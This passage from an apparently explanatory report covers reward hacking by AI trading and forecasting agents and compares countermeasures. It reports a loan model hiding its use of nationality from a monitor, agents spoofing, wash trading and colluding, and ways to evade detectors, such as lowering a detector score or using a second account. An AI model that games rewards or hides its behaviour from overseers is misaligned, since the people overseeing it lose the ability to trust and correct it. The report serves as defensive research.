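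This fits Tran and Yu's test, where myopic credit prevented high prices in the pricing game but did not reduce the restraint of agents that ignored their rivals.

The approval score can bring the problem back if it depends on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model did next, the loan model learned to pass nationality to that copy. Similarly, an overseer who approved orders according to where the price went afterwards would reward the agent for pushing the price.

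Myopic credit also discourages useful planning. An agent would have no reason to keep its first order small so that the next one gets a better price. Ye and colleagues used a form of myopic credit, giving each forecast only its own score. In one version, the model kept a notebook between dates but got no credit for notes that improved later forecasts.

### Separating the forecaster from the trader

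A developer can train a forecaster on accuracy and let a fixed formula place the trades. As long as nobody trains the formula on profit, it can't learn to spoof, push prices, bluff, trade with itself or hold back.

This need not reduce profit much. Gu and colleagues prove that if a forecaster beats the market on a proper score, betting by a formula matched to that score has a positive expected profit, provided that price impact costs no more than the disagreement bonus. For the Brier score, the formula is to buy 2(p − q) contracts, as described above. They tested it in simulations on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. With Claude Fable 5's forecasts, it returned 29.0%, which was 26.8 percentage points more than betting only on the largest disagreements with the market. The simulations assumed no price impact, so large traders should expect lower returns.

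The forecaster can still improve its score by making an event more predictable, so the developer has to limit what it can do:

- **Tools.** A forecaster that can only read filtered search results can't delay a release, send threats or edit a record. Filters also reduce leaks, as they did in Afifi's training.
- **Stakes.** A limit on holdings reduces the profit from interfering with an event or its settlement, but it must cover all copies of the agent. Small stakes also make simulated fills more realistic and reduce the money available from news races and arbitrage.
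- **Publication.** A forecast that stays private until settlement can't influence readers, but readers can't use it either. If the trading formula makes large purchases, the price may reveal the forecast anyway.

The forecaster should not see the account's positions. A language model with information about how its operator makes money might act to increase the operator's profits even without a reward for doing so.

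### Penalising what a detector recognises

With a detector, the developer can subtract a penalty from profit:

reward = profit − λD,

where D is the detector's output between 0 and 1 and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a hack earns $100, λ is $200 and D is 0.9. The agent loses $80 and has a reason to stop. If a variation of the hack lowers D to 0.2, the agent gains $60, even if the variation does just as much damage.

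The detector has become a second proxy, and an agent can satisfy it either by behaving better or by becoming harder to detect. Byrd's reward shaping had this weakness, though it greatly reduced the losses of traders who read the order book.

The loan experiment shows that a clean monitoring record can prove little. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality, and both models almost never triggered it, although one was using nationality in its decisions. Training against the monitor may not have caused the concealment, because the model still hid its use of nationality when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality.

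Some hacks are hard to detect from orders. A bluff looks like an honest trade that turned out wrong, waiting produces no orders, and colluding agents just trade less. A detector could flag large orders placed just before settlement, but not someone delaying a launch or heating a thermometer to change the outcome.

A second detector kept out of training would help here, as with Byrd's agents. Kurshan and colleagues propose a more elaborate version, with separate checks alongside each model, across the firm, at the regulator and at independent auditors. Different organisations would run the checks, so one compromised system would not disable them all.

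### Blocking orders before they reach the market

A developer or broker can also block an order instead of penalising it afterwards. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks in 1,680 simulated sessions with two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models had legitimate tasks, either buying a fixed quantity cheaply or making a market by offering both to buy and to sell. They saw the order book and placed orders once a minute for 12 minutes. The researchers did not train them on profit.

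The checks rejected orders that would trade with the model's own waiting orders. They also limited order size, the number of price levels and the quantity waiting on each side. Separate detectors looked for suspicious patterns, and every alert they raised was for a model trading with itself. The table gives Sonnet's results as a market maker. Two-sided fills are the smaller of the quantity it bought and the quantity it sold.

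| Prompt | Checks | Sessions with an alert | Average two-sided fills |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Task only | No | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Task only | Yes | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Task and a reminder about conduct | No | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Task and a reminder about conduct | Yes | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

The checks guaranteed zero alerts because they blocked every order that could have caused a self-trade, so the zeros don't show whether Sonnet had learned to behave better. The original alerts are also weak evidence of dishonesty, because a market maker can trade with itself by accident when it updates its offers. A deliberate wash trader could avoid the checks by using a second account.

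Across both prompts, the checks reduced two-sided fills by about 15%. Most of that reduction seems to have had little to do with the alerts. Of 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on price levels and only 16 would have traded with Sonnet's own orders. The one-sentence reminder prevented most of Sonnet's alerts without detectably reducing its fills, but it reduced Haiku's fills with no clear benefit to Haiku.

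In separate tests, fixed rules missed some strategies found by a search program. A learned detector caught them but also flagged 15% of a legitimate large trader's sessions. If one in 1,000 of that trader's sessions were manipulative, the detector would raise about 150 false alerts for every real case. Using the detector as a training penalty could teach an agent to avoid honest market making.

### The five measures compared

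"Removes" means the hack no longer earns reward if the developer meets the conditions described above. A model may still have the habit from earlier training. Entries marked (r) are supported only by reasoning, including calculations and proofs. The others have some experimental support, often from a simpler setting than a real market. The fourth column assumes a fixed trading formula and a forecaster trained on accuracy, and the last column includes checks that block orders.

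| Hack | Score the forecast | One trade at an earlier price | Myopic credit | Separate the forecaster and limit its access | Detectors and order checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using leaked answers | Reduces (r) | No effect (r) | No effect (r) | Reduces | No effect (r) |
| Exploiting unrealistic fills | Removes (r) | No effect (r) | No effect (r) | Reduces (r) | No effect (r) |
| Spoofing | Removes (r) | Removes (r) | Removes (r) | Removes (r) | Reduces |
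| Price pushing for resale | Removes (r) | Removes (r) | Removes (r) | Removes (r) | Reduces (r) |
| Bluffing and waiting | Removes (r) | Removes (r) | Removes (r) | Removes (r) | No effect (r) |
| News races and arbitrage | Removes (r) | No effect (r) | No effect (r) | Reduces (r) | No effect (r) |
| Wash trading for bonuses | Removes (r) | Removes (r) | No effect (r) | Removes (r) | Reduces |
| Collusion enforced by retaliation | Removes (r) | Removes (r) | Removes | Removes (r) | No effect (r) |
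| Restraint from habit or biased learning | Removes (r) | Reduces (r) | No effect | Removes (r) | No effect (r) |
| Influencing the event | No effect (r) | No effect (r) | Reduces (r) | Reduces (r) | No effect (r) |
| Influencing settlement | No effect (r) | No effect (r) | Reduces | Reduces (r) | Reduces (r) |
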